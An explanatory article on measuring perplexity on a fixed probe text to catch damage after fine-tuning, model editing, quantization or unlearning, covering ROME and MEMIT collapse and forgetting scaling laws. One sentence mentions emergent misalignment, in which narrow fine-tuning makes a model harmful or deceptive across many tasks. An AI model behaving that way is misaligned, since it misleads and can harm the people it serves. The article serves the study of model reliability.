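# Using perplexity to detect damage after a language model's weights are changed

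## What perplexity measures and how model weights are changed

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a given text, so lower values mean better prediction. Frederick Jelinek and colleagues proposed it in 1977 to describe the difficulty of speech recognition tasks, and researchers still use it to compare language models. It can also help detect damage after a model's weights are changed. The weights are the numbers, usually billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Developers often alter them again after training to add a skill, correct a fact or make the model cheaper to run, and any such update can harm abilities the developer did not mean to change. To check for this harm, a developer measures perplexity on one fixed passage, the probe text, before and after the update. If perplexity has risen substantially, the developer may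 stop training or restore the earlier weights (a rollback).

### From tokens to perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with tens or hundreds of thousands of entries in current models. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

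Scoring a text does not require the model to write anything. The developer feeds the text in and looks up, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. One pass through the model yields these probabilities for every position at once, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, explain. The negative natural logarithm of each probability is the log loss for that token, in units called nats. A token that the model gave probability 1 costs nothing, one at 0.5 costs 0.69, and one at 0.01 costs 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the average:

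perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before it) )

where N is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. A model that spreads its probability evenly over k tokens at every step has a perplexity of exactly k, so a perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Take a text of four tokens, and suppose an update halves the probability of the third.

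| Token | Probability before | Log loss before | Probability after | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Average | | 1.151 | | 1.325 |
| Perplexity | | 3.16 | | 3.76 |

The perplexity ratio, after divided by before, is 3.76 / 3.16 = 1.19. Its logarithm, 0.173, is the change in average log loss. The ratio depends heavily on the length of the text. Halving the probability of one token in a thousand gives a ratio of only 1.0007, while a ratio of 1.19 on a long passage means that the probabilities of the correct tokens fell by about 16 per cent on (geometric) average. Every occurrence of a token counts equally in that average, so frequent strings can dominate it. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for how well models fit many kinds of text, points out this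 weakness.

### What has to stay the same

A perplexity figure means little unless the reader knows the tokenizer, the text and the amount of context used. The tokenizer matters because perplexity is computed from an average over tokens, and different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *The Languini Kitchen* (2023) therefore treats perplexities as directly comparable only when the tokenization is the same.

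Differences between tokenizers can greatly distort comparisons of perplexity. According to *zip2zip* (2025), a paper on adaptive vocabularies, Llama 3's tokenizer averages 4.1 bytes of program code per token, and Gemma 3's averages 3.3. (An unaccented English letter takes one byte to store.) If two models predicted the same code equally well, at 0.7 bits per byte, the one with Llama's tokenizer would have a perplexity of 7.3 and the one with Gemma's would have a perplexity of 5.0.

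The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes, which is a property of the text alone. Biderman and colleagues give the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × log₂(perplexity)

This is current practice. *Byte Language Models* (2026), for example, reports bits per byte on the OLMo 3 model's validation set, which contains 18,523 documents from web pages, books, scientific papers, code and other sources.

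Loss per byte removes the token count from the comparison but still depends partly on the tokenizer, even though many papers call it "tokenizer-agnostic". *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) showed this with untrained models, which give every token in the vocabulary about the same probability. These models have learned nothing, so a measure that ignored the tokenizer would score them all alike. Their loss per byte is the number of tokens per byte times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A bigger vocabulary lowers the number of tokens per byte and raises the logarithm, but the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, a vocabulary of around 24,000 gave the best score, and two published tokenizers with 200,000 entries each differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

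The choice of tokenizer doesn't distort most damage checks, because the earlier and updated models normally share one. They use the same number of tokens per byte on a given text, so any advantage from the tokenizer cancels out. The tokenizer can distort the comparison only when the update changes the vocabulary, as *zip2zip* does by merging tokens that often occur together into longer ones. With this method, Phi-3.5's perplexity per byte on multilingual web text rose from 1.88 to 2.00, and part of that rise may come from the new vocabulary rather than from the model's predictions.

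A token is easier to predict with more text before it, so the way a long document is split into windows changes its perplexity. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports a perplexity of 19.44 for a GPT-2 model on a text split into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 for the same model and text with overlapping blocks. The weights are identical in both runs, but the first perplexity is 1.18 times the second, about the same ratio as the "damage" in the four-token example.

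### How developers change weights, and what can go wrong

**Fine-tuning** is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Each step adjusts the weights to make the new data more probable. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices instead. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) used only 30 training steps and 400 sentences to make a model write about a chosen concept, such as carrots.

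**Model editing** directly changes selected weights to alter one or more facts. The method ROME, as described in *Navigating the Dual Facets* (Lin, Beigi and colleagues, 2024), treats one weight matrix as a store that returns a value (the fact) for a key (the subject). It then solves for a new matrix that returns the new value for one key while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, while MEND trains a second network to compute the weight change.

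**Unlearning** changes a model's weights to remove particular knowledge or text. One common method is to run training in reverse on the unwanted material, which raises the model's loss on it. Since this is meant to raise perplexity on that material, a check for damage needs a different probe text.

**Quantization** saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16. The rounding slightly changes nearly every weight. **Pruning** also makes a model smaller, by deleting weights that seem to contribute little or setting them to zero.

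Any of these can go wrong, and in different ways. Collapse is a broad failure in which task scores drop to about the level of random guessing and the output is often incoherent. Lin and colleagues edited LLaMA-2-7B one fact at a time. After ten edits with MEMIT, its average over eight benchmarks was 32.6, against 32.7 at the start. After a hundred, the average was 3.1. The model scored at or near zero on every benchmark except a four-option multiple-choice test, where its 22.9 per cent was no better than guessing. For some facts, a single edit causes collapse.

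Forgetting is a gradual loss of earlier abilities or knowledge as a model trains on new data, and it can affect some abilities while sparing others. As a baseline for its own method, *zip2zip* continued to fine-tune Phi-3.5 with LoRA on about 100 million tokens. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, fell from 0.82 to 0.40, while its scores on six other benchmarks stayed within about three points of their earlier values. Perplexity per byte on multilingual web text stayed at 1.88. The drop on GSM8K does not show whether the model lost the ability to do the arithmetic or only stopped laying out answers in the expected form.

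A model's behaviour can change without any loss of ability. It may answer in another style, refuse different requests or give worse advice. Developers often want such changes. After fine-tuning on carrots, one of the small models that Macocco and colleagues tested answered a request for a myth with a fluent, rather ornate tale about a lone carrot on a dark night. The change is unwelcome in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to harmful or deceptive behaviour across many others.

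### Scoring human text and scoring the model's own output

The damage check described so far uses the updated model to score a fixed human-written text. Researchers also use the word "perplexity" for a different measurement, in which the model under test generates text and another model scores it. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) compare the two and show why only perplexity on fixed text reliably falls when a model improves.

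A model's expected log loss on human text is the sum of two parts. One is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model. The other is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, given by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The entropy depends only on the text, so updating the model doesn't change it. If the loss on a large enough sample rises after an update, the gap must have widened.

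Generative perplexity, the score that another model gives to generated text, splits in the same way, except that the entropy is now the generator's, which shrinks as its output becomes less varied. A falling score can therefore mean that the text has moved closer to the scoring model's distribution, or that the generator has begun to repeat itself. A generator gets the lowest possible score by always producing the sequence that is most probable under the scoring model.

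Franca and Tong built such absurd generators to see how well they would do. One had no training and cycled through the 64 most common tokens of a corpus in order of frequency. It scored 29.4, while real text from the same corpus scored 56.9.

Repetitive text gets low perplexity because each repetition of a phrase makes another more probable. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on text-recognition models, explains this effect in its account of degenerate output. Macocco and colleagues used a separate model, OLMo2-13B, to score various generated passages. A passage that only repeated that carrots are carrot had a perplexity of 4.29, while four well-formed passages ranged from 5.15 to 50.31. The highest score was for a short, grammatical question about the sound of the carrot. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation with fluency was zero for perplexity and 0.81 for a cruder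 statistic, the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

A perplexity threshold can still miss broken output. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) studies activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs but leaves its weights unchanged. The study excluded any setting whose output had more than ten times the baseline perplexity. One setting passed with a ratio of only 1.15, even though it produced little except variations on the word "singular".

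Lin and colleagues met the same problem with edited models. They used another model, Vicuna-7B, to score the answers and noticed that repetition lowered the scores. To penalize it, they multiplied perplexity by e^(1−ρ), where ρ is the share of distinct word sequences in the answer. That factor can never exceed 2.72. Even the maximum penalty would raise the carrot loop's perplexity only to 11.7, still below three of the four well-formed passages. The adjusted scores can also make severe damage look moderate. After a hundred ROME edits to the fifth layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the adjusted perplexity of its answers was 14.04, up from 7.63 after the first edit. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, had meanwhile fallen from 49.6 to 19.0 per cent, about what guessing would give.

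Measuring perplexity on a fixed human text prevents a damaged model from scoring well by predicting its own repetitive output. If the updated model's probabilities have shifted towards repetitive loops, ordinary prose becomes less probable and the loss rises. However, the model receives the correct preceding words at every position, so the check doesn't test how it continues from its own mistakes. The check could miss a fault that appears only in free writing, so it is sensible to also read a few samples of the model's output.

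### Why developers use it anyway

Perplexity's main attraction is that it is easy to measure. Any ordinary text can serve as the test, since the right answer at each position is the next token. Nobody has to write questions or label answers, and no person or second model has to judge the output. By contrast, the eight benchmarks that Lin and colleagues ran on their edited models contain about 38,000 items in total. Macocco and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model to rate fluency, then scored 1,200 passages by hand to check whether its ratings were reliable.

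Language models also process existing text much faster than they generate new text. *zip2zip* reports that Phi-3.5, which has about 4 billion parameters, processed long prompts at roughly 5,000 tokens a second on a single H100 data-centre chip but generated text at only 53. At 5,000 tokens a second, a probe text of 300,000 tokens takes one minute. A similar model on an Apple M1 computer processed about 200 tokens a second, at which rate the same text takes 25 minutes. A developer can therefore repeat the check many times during one training run.

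The only firm requirement for measuring perplexity is access to the model's token probabilities. Anyone who has the weights can compute these, but customers who use a model through a company's interface often can't get them. Biderman and colleagues note that many providers withhold or restrict them. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a provider's servers may therefore be able to change its weights but not measure its perplexity.

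## Detecting sudden collapse after a model edit

A single model edit takes little computation, and a developer may want to make thousands, but any one of them could damage the model. Running a set of benchmarks after each edit is too slow to be practical. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring perplexity instead. They also reported that changing one fact can be enough to ruin a model, a danger that earlier evaluations had overlooked.

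Yang and colleagues found this sudden collapse with ROME, a method that rewrites one weight matrix to change a single fact. They took their edits from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for testing editing methods. They applied each edit to a fresh copy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and measured the copy's perplexity. A few copies had extremely high perplexity, and the 30 with the highest also did markedly worse on three standard tasks. In a separate example, an edit to record that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter left GPT-J unable to write coherent text.

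### Building the alarm

The probe text, called ME-PPL, contains 10,000 English sentences averaging about 23 words. They come from seven collections, in roughly the proportions developers use for training. Half are from OpenWebText and a quarter from C4, both collections of web pages. Subsets of 1,000 and 50 sentences make repeated checks faster. Even with the smaller subset, which has about 1,100 words, testing single edits with four methods on three models and two sets of facts took about 43 days on one A100 data-centre chip. The sentences are unconnected, so the model has little context, which partly explains why perplexity was already 68 for GPT-2-XL, 50 for GPT-J and 37 for Llama2-7b before any edits.

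To test whether perplexity tracks ability, Yang and colleagues damaged each model to 23 different degrees. They spread twenty perplexity levels as evenly as they could between the model's original perplexity and 1,000, then added three near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. They accepted any editing method that produced roughly the right perplexity. For instance, eighteen consecutive fine-tuning edits raised Llama2-7b's perplexity to 97, while one ROME edit raised it to 9,613.

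The researchers then tested all the damaged models on PIQA (choosing between two answers to a question about the physical world), HellaSwag (choosing the best of four endings) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). They also tested Llama2-7b, the most capable of the three, on Natural Questions (factual recall), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and four of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They compared perplexity with task scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models on each scale, not the size of the gaps between them. Higher perplexity was associated with lower scores on every task (p < 0.01). Based on these results, the researchers counted any edited model with a perplexity above 1,000 as collapsed.

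A fixed perplexity threshold of 1,000 allows different amounts of damage in different models. GPT-2-XL reaches it after its perplexity rises about 15-fold. Llama2-7b starts with a lower perplexity and reaches it only after a 27-fold rise, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct tokens has fallen to about 1/27 of its original value. Models that predict text better can therefore deteriorate more before they reach the threshold, which is surely backwards. A threshold on the ratio of perplexity after the edit to perplexity before it would avoid this.

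### What the alarm caught

When ROME was used to edit facts from CounterFact, a single edit pushed perplexity above 1,000 in 77 cases for GPT-2-XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama2-7b. These cases make up at most 0.4 per cent of the facts for each model, but the damage was severe. The worst edit to each model had the following effect.

| Model | Perplexity | PIQA (guessing: 0.50) | HellaSwag (guessing: 0.25) | LAMBADA (guessing: 0) |
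|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 68 → 179,838 | 0.708 → 0.527 | 0.400 → 0.257 | 0.446 → 0.000 |
| GPT-J | 50 → 184,391 | 0.754 → 0.519 | 0.495 → 0.262 | 0.614 → 0.000 |
| Llama2-7b | 37 → 7,751 | 0.785 → 0.509 | 0.571 → 0.261 | 0.681 → 0.001 |

Once a model has collapsed, its exact perplexity is of very little use for judging how broken it is. Llama2-7b with a perplexity of 7,751 was about as broken as GPT-J at 184,391.

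Model-editing researchers already checked for side effects using locality, which is whether the model still gives the same answers to unrelated questions. Yang and colleagues compared locality with perplexity on two edits to GPT-2-XL.

| Edit | Locality | Perplexity | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of Motion: Apple → Microsoft | 1 | 6,274.74 | 0.546 |
| Headquarters of Vanderbilt University: Nashville → Toronto | 0 | 68.38 | 0.708 |

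The wrecked model got the maximum locality score and the healthy one got zero. Locality is tested on a small sample of unrelated questions, which can easily miss damage elsewhere, and completing a short factual prompt uses only a fraction of what a language model can do. These two chosen examples prove that locality can be completely wrong, but they don't establish how often it is. A standard fluency measure, based on how varied the model's word sequences are, was little better, with scores of 612 for the collapsed model and 643 for the healthy one.

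Averaging makes collapse even harder to detect. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) made 5,000 separate ROME edits to GPT-J. Some edits produced abnormally large weight changes, a sign of collapse, but the new fact became more probable than the old one after 99.9 per cent of the edits. A model can lose nearly all its other abilities and still pass a test that only compares the probabilities of two answers.

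Yang and colleagues collected the 107 facts that had caused collapse in any of the three models into a set called HardCF. They then applied all 107 edits in a row to the same model. Nearly every combination of editing method and model collapsed, in each case within 60 edits. One exception was MEMIT on GPT-2-XL, where perplexity was still low at the end (72.92), but only 23 of the 107 edits had worked. Perplexity can stay flat because an edit did no harm or because it had no effect, so a developer has to check separately that the model has learned the new fact.

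In most of the hard facts for GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt. The researchers gave this pattern to GPT-3.5 and had it write new examples, such as changing what France is famous for from the Eiffel Tower to pyramids. Of the 1,392 generated edits, 469 raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity above 1,000 when each was applied alone with ROME, and these became a second test set, HardEdit. That is a third of the candidates, nearly a hundred times the rate in CounterFact, so the pattern was a good predictor of collapse. ROME's poor results on HardEdit are partly due to selection, because the examples were chosen for ROME's failures on them. The results for other methods are more informative. For example, fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move raised GPT-J's perplexity to 2,109 on HardEdit, compared with only 269 on HardCF.

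### Damage below the threshold

A correlation measured over perplexities from 37 to 50,000 is weak evidence about small rises. Twenty perplexity levels spread evenly up to 1,000 are about 50 points apart, so even the mildest damage planned for Llama2-7b would have more than doubled its perplexity. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a rise of 5 or 20 per cent means. A rank correlation can also stay high when the few mildest cases are in the wrong order.

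The paper's own results include a case where the perplexity alarm missed serious damage. Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 107 ordinary facts into Llama2-7b, one after another. The model's perplexity rose from 37.25 to 99.8, a tenth of the alarm level. The last column below shows the share of each score's margin above guessing that remained after the edits.

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
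|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.785 | 0.707 | 73% |
| LAMBADA | 0.681 | 0.492 | 72% |
| HellaSwag | 0.571 | 0.475 | 70% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.204 | 0.069 | 34% |
| MMLU (four subjects) | 0.369 | 0.283 | 28% |
| Natural Questions | 0.186 | 0.012 | 6% |

The paper describes MEMIT as having preserved the model's capabilities on these ordinary facts, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Natural Questions counts only exact matches, so some of the drop could come from the model wording its answers differently. But wording can't explain the whole drop, because accuracy on the multiple-choice MMLU questions also fell most of the way to chance.

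The same weakness appears in the original correlations, which were lower for Natural Questions and SQuAD 2.0 than for the other tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute this to scores that fell early to the level of guessing. Perplexity still had much further to rise when the model lost these abilities.

The problem was partly the threshold of 1,000, which was too high to register two large rises in perplexity. A value of 99.8 is 2.7 times the starting value, so the average log loss had risen by almost a full nat per token. Anyone watching the ratio would have noticed. The perplexity of the fine-tuned GPT-J that finished HardCF at 269 had risen more than fivefold.

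Yang and colleagues proposed using perplexity to catch drastic changes in an edited model, not as a precise way to compare the abilities of different models. It works well for that purpose, but an edit that passes this check isn't necessarily safe. Even accuracy tests may miss some harm. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports damage to a model's judgement of evidence without a loss of accuracy.

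### Why one edit can do so much damage

The first clue was the size of the weight changes, which were far larger in a collapsed copy of Llama2-7b than in a stable one. The same group traced the cause in a second paper, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. ROME calculates its change to the weight matrix W as

Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where k is the key (the model's internal representation of the subject), v is the value that will produce the new fact, and C summarizes the keys that the layer normally receives. The top of the fraction is a matrix. The bottom is a single number that scales the whole change. For GPT-2-XL, this number averaged 9.60 in ordinary edits and 0.04 in edits that caused collapse. Dividing by something so small made the weight change hundreds of times larger.

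In ROME's formula, the same key appears twice in the denominator, so the denominator is always positive and gets close to zero only when the key itself is tiny. But the published code mixed two versions of the key. One was an average over several random pieces of text placed before the subject, which helps the edit hold in different contexts. The other came from the subject with nothing before it. The product of these two keys can be close to zero even when both are large, if they point in sufficiently different directions.

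For most subjects, the two keys are similar and the mistake is harmless. The exception is a single-token subject at the start of the prompt, such as "France" in "France is a part of the". These models build each token's representation from that token and the ones before it, so the first token has no context. In GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, its representation is quite unlike that of any later token. Adding text before the subject moves it out of first position, so the two keys no longer match.

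Llama2-7b avoids this because its tokenizer puts a special marker at the start of every input. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, the model collapsed on such subjects too. Llama2-7b's own 21 bad cases instead had subjects that ended in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and the researchers did not explain these cases.

Gupta and colleagues independently found the same coding mistake, and both groups corrected it by using one version of the key throughout. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the highest perplexity among GPT-2-XL's problem edits fell from 26,085 to 70.7. But only 5 per cent of those edits now took effect when the prompt began with the subject, because the model used a key that the edit had not changed. When random text was added before the prompt, they all took effect. Perplexity was near normal in the corrected models even when the edit had failed.

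Most of the single-edit collapses therefore came from an error in one program, which makes them weaker evidence that editing is inherently dangerous. They are still fairly good evidence that monitoring perplexity works, because it revealed a fault that the standard editing measures had missed, without anyone needing to know the cause.

*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a graphical tool for inspecting edits and includes a small replication that tested the explanation on new facts. The replication used the tool to make three ROME edits to GPT-2-XL and checked each with the 50-sentence version of ME-PPL. Placing Sri Lanka to the south of Australia put a subject of several tokens at the start of the prompt, while making Paris the capital of Germany put a one-token subject in the middle. Neither edit did noticeable harm. Moving China to Antarctica combined the two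 risk factors, a one-token subject and a position at the start of the prompt, and perplexity rose 50-fold. The size of the weight change and the denominator in the update formula were both off by three orders of magnitude. With the corrected code from Gupta and colleagues, all three values returned to normal. Three edits are too few to establish a failure rate, but they were well chosen to separate the two conditions.

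### Collapse over many edits

Correcting ROME's code improved long runs of edits but did not make them safe. After 5,000 consecutive edits to GPT-J, the corrected version scored 80.2 on a combined measure of editing quality, compared with 57.5 for the original. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the weight changes keep growing and that the model's other abilities still decline over many edits. This damage comes from accumulated changes, and later research explains much of why it ends in sudden collapse.

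*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a weight matrix the edits disturb. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into components, each of which responds to one direction in the input and produces one direction in the output, with a strength called its singular value. Much of the model's performance depends on a few strong components. When the researchers rebuilt matrices in LLaMA3-8B from only the strongest components, making up 5 per cent of the total strength, the model kept about 63 per cent of its performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Random changes of a fixed size sharply reduced performance when they affected the strongest components, but had little effect when they affected the weakest.

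The researchers then made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. Editing success and GLUE scores held up for about ten rounds, then deteriorated quickly and had almost completely collapsed by the twentieth. Over the same rounds, the strongest directions gradually rotated until they were nearly at right angles to their original orientation.

The timing does not match perfectly, because similarity between the original and edited versions of the strong components dropped sharply only after about round 15, some five rounds after performance had begun to fall. Zhang and colleagues found more persuasive evidence by removing from each update any part that affected the strongest directions. Models with this protection kept an average of 86 per cent of their performance after 10,000 edits, whereas the performance of MEMIT without it had fallen to near zero by 3,000 edits.

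This protection also stopped the weights from growing, so we can't tell from this experiment whether direction or size matters more. In one layer of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the matrix's norm, a standard measure of its size, from 106 to 20,947 without the protection, but only to 163 with it.

Growth on this scale suggests a feedback loop, and Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, describe one. In a simplified version of the method, each edit changes the squared norm of the matrix by

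(‖new value‖² − ‖old value‖²) / ‖key‖²

As the matrix's norm grows, the values that the editor calculates for new facts also grow, and faster than the old values they replace. Each edit therefore multiplies the squared norm by a roughly constant factor above one, so the norm grows exponentially. Rescaling each new value to the length typical of the unedited model stops this feedback. On Llama3-8B, this one-line change delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. With AlphaEdit, a method that tries to protect existing knowledge, the model collapsed at 4,000 edits without rescaling but did not collapse within the nearly 21,000 edits tested with it.

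In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a seemingly milder result for the same kind of method. The norm grows at most in proportion to the number of edits when each edit ignores the earlier ones, and at most logarithmically when the editor takes them into account. The proof assumes that the keys and corrections stay within fixed limits. The researchers acknowledge that they exceed those limits near collapse, which is when explosive growth begins. The two accounts are compatible if the feedback loop is what pushes the keys and corrections past the limits.

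When only one layer is edited, the paper's method keeps the matrix equal to the one a developer would get by editing all the facts together. The limit on the matrix's growth then no longer depends on the number of edits. On Qwen3-8B, between the 1,000th and the 10,000th CounterFact edit, the success rate fell from 98.8 to 91.3 per cent, and MMLU accuracy fell only from 72.5 to 70.5 per cent. Whether a long run of edits causes collapse therefore depends on the editing method.

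Edits can also interfere with one another. *DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes each update as a trigger, which responds to the subject, and an effect on the layer's output. An unrelated subject can partly activate an earlier trigger, and the unwanted effects add up when they point in similar directions. In both GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8B, editing success declined as this interference accumulated, then fell steeply once the interference passed a certain level.

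The main practical difficulty in monitoring a run of edits is that collapse is abrupt. A model that looks fine after 1,000 edits may be useless after 2,000, so one check at the end comes too late to save the work. Measuring perplexity takes little enough compute to do after every batch. Measuring the norm of the edited matrix takes even less and requires no probe text. It is less clear how much warning either would give, since Zhang and colleagues tracked GLUE scores through the collapse rather than perplexity. All the language models edited in these studies also had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may fail after a different number of edits.

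## Rising loss as a measure of forgetting during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually damages a model more gradually than a long run of edits does. Task scores may fall by a few points without a sudden jump in perplexity. Researchers therefore measure forgetting by how much the loss on general text rises during training. They mostly report the rise in log loss, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of perplexity after training to perplexity before it.

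Pretraining minimizes a model's log loss on an enormous collection of text. When that text is varied, predicting it well takes grammar, facts, some arithmetic and some programming. Fine-tuning then minimizes the loss on much narrower data, and nothing in that objective keeps the loss on the original kind of text low. If the model gets worse at predicting unseen text of that kind, it has lost some of what it learned in pretraining, or at least stopped using it.

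The probe text should resemble the original training data, because forgetting will barely raise the loss on text that the model never learned to predict. It should also be about as varied as the original data, or forgetting in the missing areas will go unnoticed. It shouldn't overlap with the fine-tuning data, which the model may memorize. Finding text that resembles the original data is often the hard part, because many developers release a model's weights but keep its training data private. Anyone else has to use a substitute that may not be close enough.

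### Predicting how much a model will forget

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) looked for a formula that predicts the rise in loss. They pretrained five models, with 41 million, 109 million, 334 million, 665 million and 1.27 billion parameters (weights), on about 100 tokens of web text per parameter. They then fine-tuned all the weights on text from one of twelve domains, including arXiv papers, Enron emails, computer code and Wikipedia. The fine-tuning sets came in five sizes, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens. The original web text made up 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5 per cent of the training data. The researchers did 1,500 runs, one for each combination of model size, domain, amount of data and mixture.

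For each run, they took the model at the point where its loss on held-out text from the new domain was lowest, which is where a developer would normally stop. They then measured its loss on the original kind of web text. The results closely fit

L = L₀ + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

where L is the loss on the original kind of text after fine-tuning and L₀ is the loss before it. D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens available, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of original data in the mixture, from 0 to 1. The other five symbols are positive constants that the researchers fitted separately for each domain. A sets the overall scale, β controls how fast forgetting grows with more fine-tuning data, and α controls how fast it shrinks in bigger models. B reflects how much the original data helps, and E is a rise that remains whatever the other values are. Forgetting grows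 with D because a larger dataset lets the model train for longer before it overfits, and its weights drift further in that time.

For arXiv papers, the constants are A = 1523, B = 544, E = 0.06, α = 0.74 and β = 0.30. With 30 million tokens and no original data, the smallest model's predicted rise is

1523 × 30,000,000^0.30 / 41,000,000^0.74 + 0.06 = 0.62 + 0.06 = 0.68

The formula takes plain counts of tokens and parameters; entering them in millions would give an absurd rise in loss of about 270. The paper doesn't give the unit of loss, but training software normally uses nats. If the paper does too, perplexity rises by a factor of e^0.68, or 1.97. The same calculation gives the rest of this table, with perplexity ratios in brackets.

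| Original data in the mixture | 41 million parameters | 1.27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.68 (1.97) | 0.11 (1.12) |
| 1% | 0.22 (1.24) | 0.07 (1.07) |
| 5% | 0.11 (1.12) | 0.06 (1.07) |

Bethune and colleagues conclude that mixing in 1 per cent of the original data is enough to prevent forgetting. That is about right for the largest model tested, but the smallest model's perplexity would still be 24 per cent higher than before. In one typical run, the 1 per cent came to only about 600,000 tokens and barely affected the loss on the new domain.

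Nearly all the remaining rise in the larger model comes from E, which the researchers attribute to the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. Pretraining ended with a very low rate, and fine-tuning used a higher, constant one. Training at the higher rate would undo some of the benefit of ending at a low one, even on the original text. A perplexity ratio of about 1.06 may therefore have nothing to do with the new data. A developer with some of the original text could check this by training on that text alone for the same number of steps and measuring the rise in perplexity.

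The ratio depends heavily on the fine-tuning domain. For the smallest model and 30 million tokens, the formula predicts a ratio of 1.19 after fine-tuning on Wikipedia but 6.2 after fine-tuning on a set of mathematics exercises, which look much less like ordinary web text. Mixing in 1 per cent of original data lowers the mathematics ratio to 1.13.

The formula's average error is 0.49 per cent of the whole loss rather than of the rise. On a loss of 3 nats, for example, the error is about 0.015, which is negligible compared with a rise of 0.68 but a fifth of a rise of 0.07. The formula therefore predicts serious forgetting well but is much less precise about mild forgetting.

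The 1 per cent result is also somewhat circular, because mixing in original text trains the model directly on the kind of text later used to measure forgetting. The loss should therefore stay low, but the model's abilities may not survive equally well, and Bethune and colleagues measured only losses.

### Whether forgetting is the price of learning

A year earlier, Kalajdzievski (2024) reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, using a different measure. The measure is the updated model's log loss on the earlier model's next-token predictions, instead of on the tokens that actually come next. It is closely related to KL divergence, but it starts above zero because the earlier model's own predictions are uncertain.

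Kalajdzievski gave three reasons for preferring this measure to ordinary loss. If the earlier model already predicted a text poorly, the loss on that text may hardly change, because there was little to forget. Fine-tuning may also improve predictions on some passages while harming others, and the two effects can cancel in the average. Finally, the earlier model may have given the actual next token a low probability, and fine-tuning may barely alter that probability even while it changes the model's top prediction.

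An experiment with Llama 2 7B chat illustrates the second reason. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned the model on 6,400 examples of instructions and answers from the OpenOrca dataset, then tested it on the harder questions in ARC, a multiple-choice science exam. Accuracy fell only from 54.1 to 52.0 per cent, but the original and fine-tuned models gave the same answer to 67.2 per cent of the questions. Some of the changed answers were probably wrong both before and after fine-tuning. At most, about 17 per cent of the questions went from right to wrong and 15 per cent from wrong to right.

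The example shows that a nearly constant average can hide a lot of change, but change isn't always damage. A model that corrected all its old mistakes would score badly on Kalajdzievski's measure. Ordinary loss at least compares the model's predictions with actual text.

For the main experiment, Kalajdzievski fine-tuned the same model with LoRA, either on OpenOrca or on 100 news articles published after the model's pretraining. Six versions of each run used added matrices of different sizes. Forgetting, measured on Wikipedia text, followed a straight line:

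forgetting = s − c × fine-tuning loss

The slope c was 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for the news articles, so an improvement of 0.1 nats on the new data went with about 0.17 and 0.11 nats of extra forgetting, respectively. The intercepts, s, were 2.05 and 3.13. The line accounted for 94.5 and 97.4 per cent of the variation, and the size of the added matrices made little difference.

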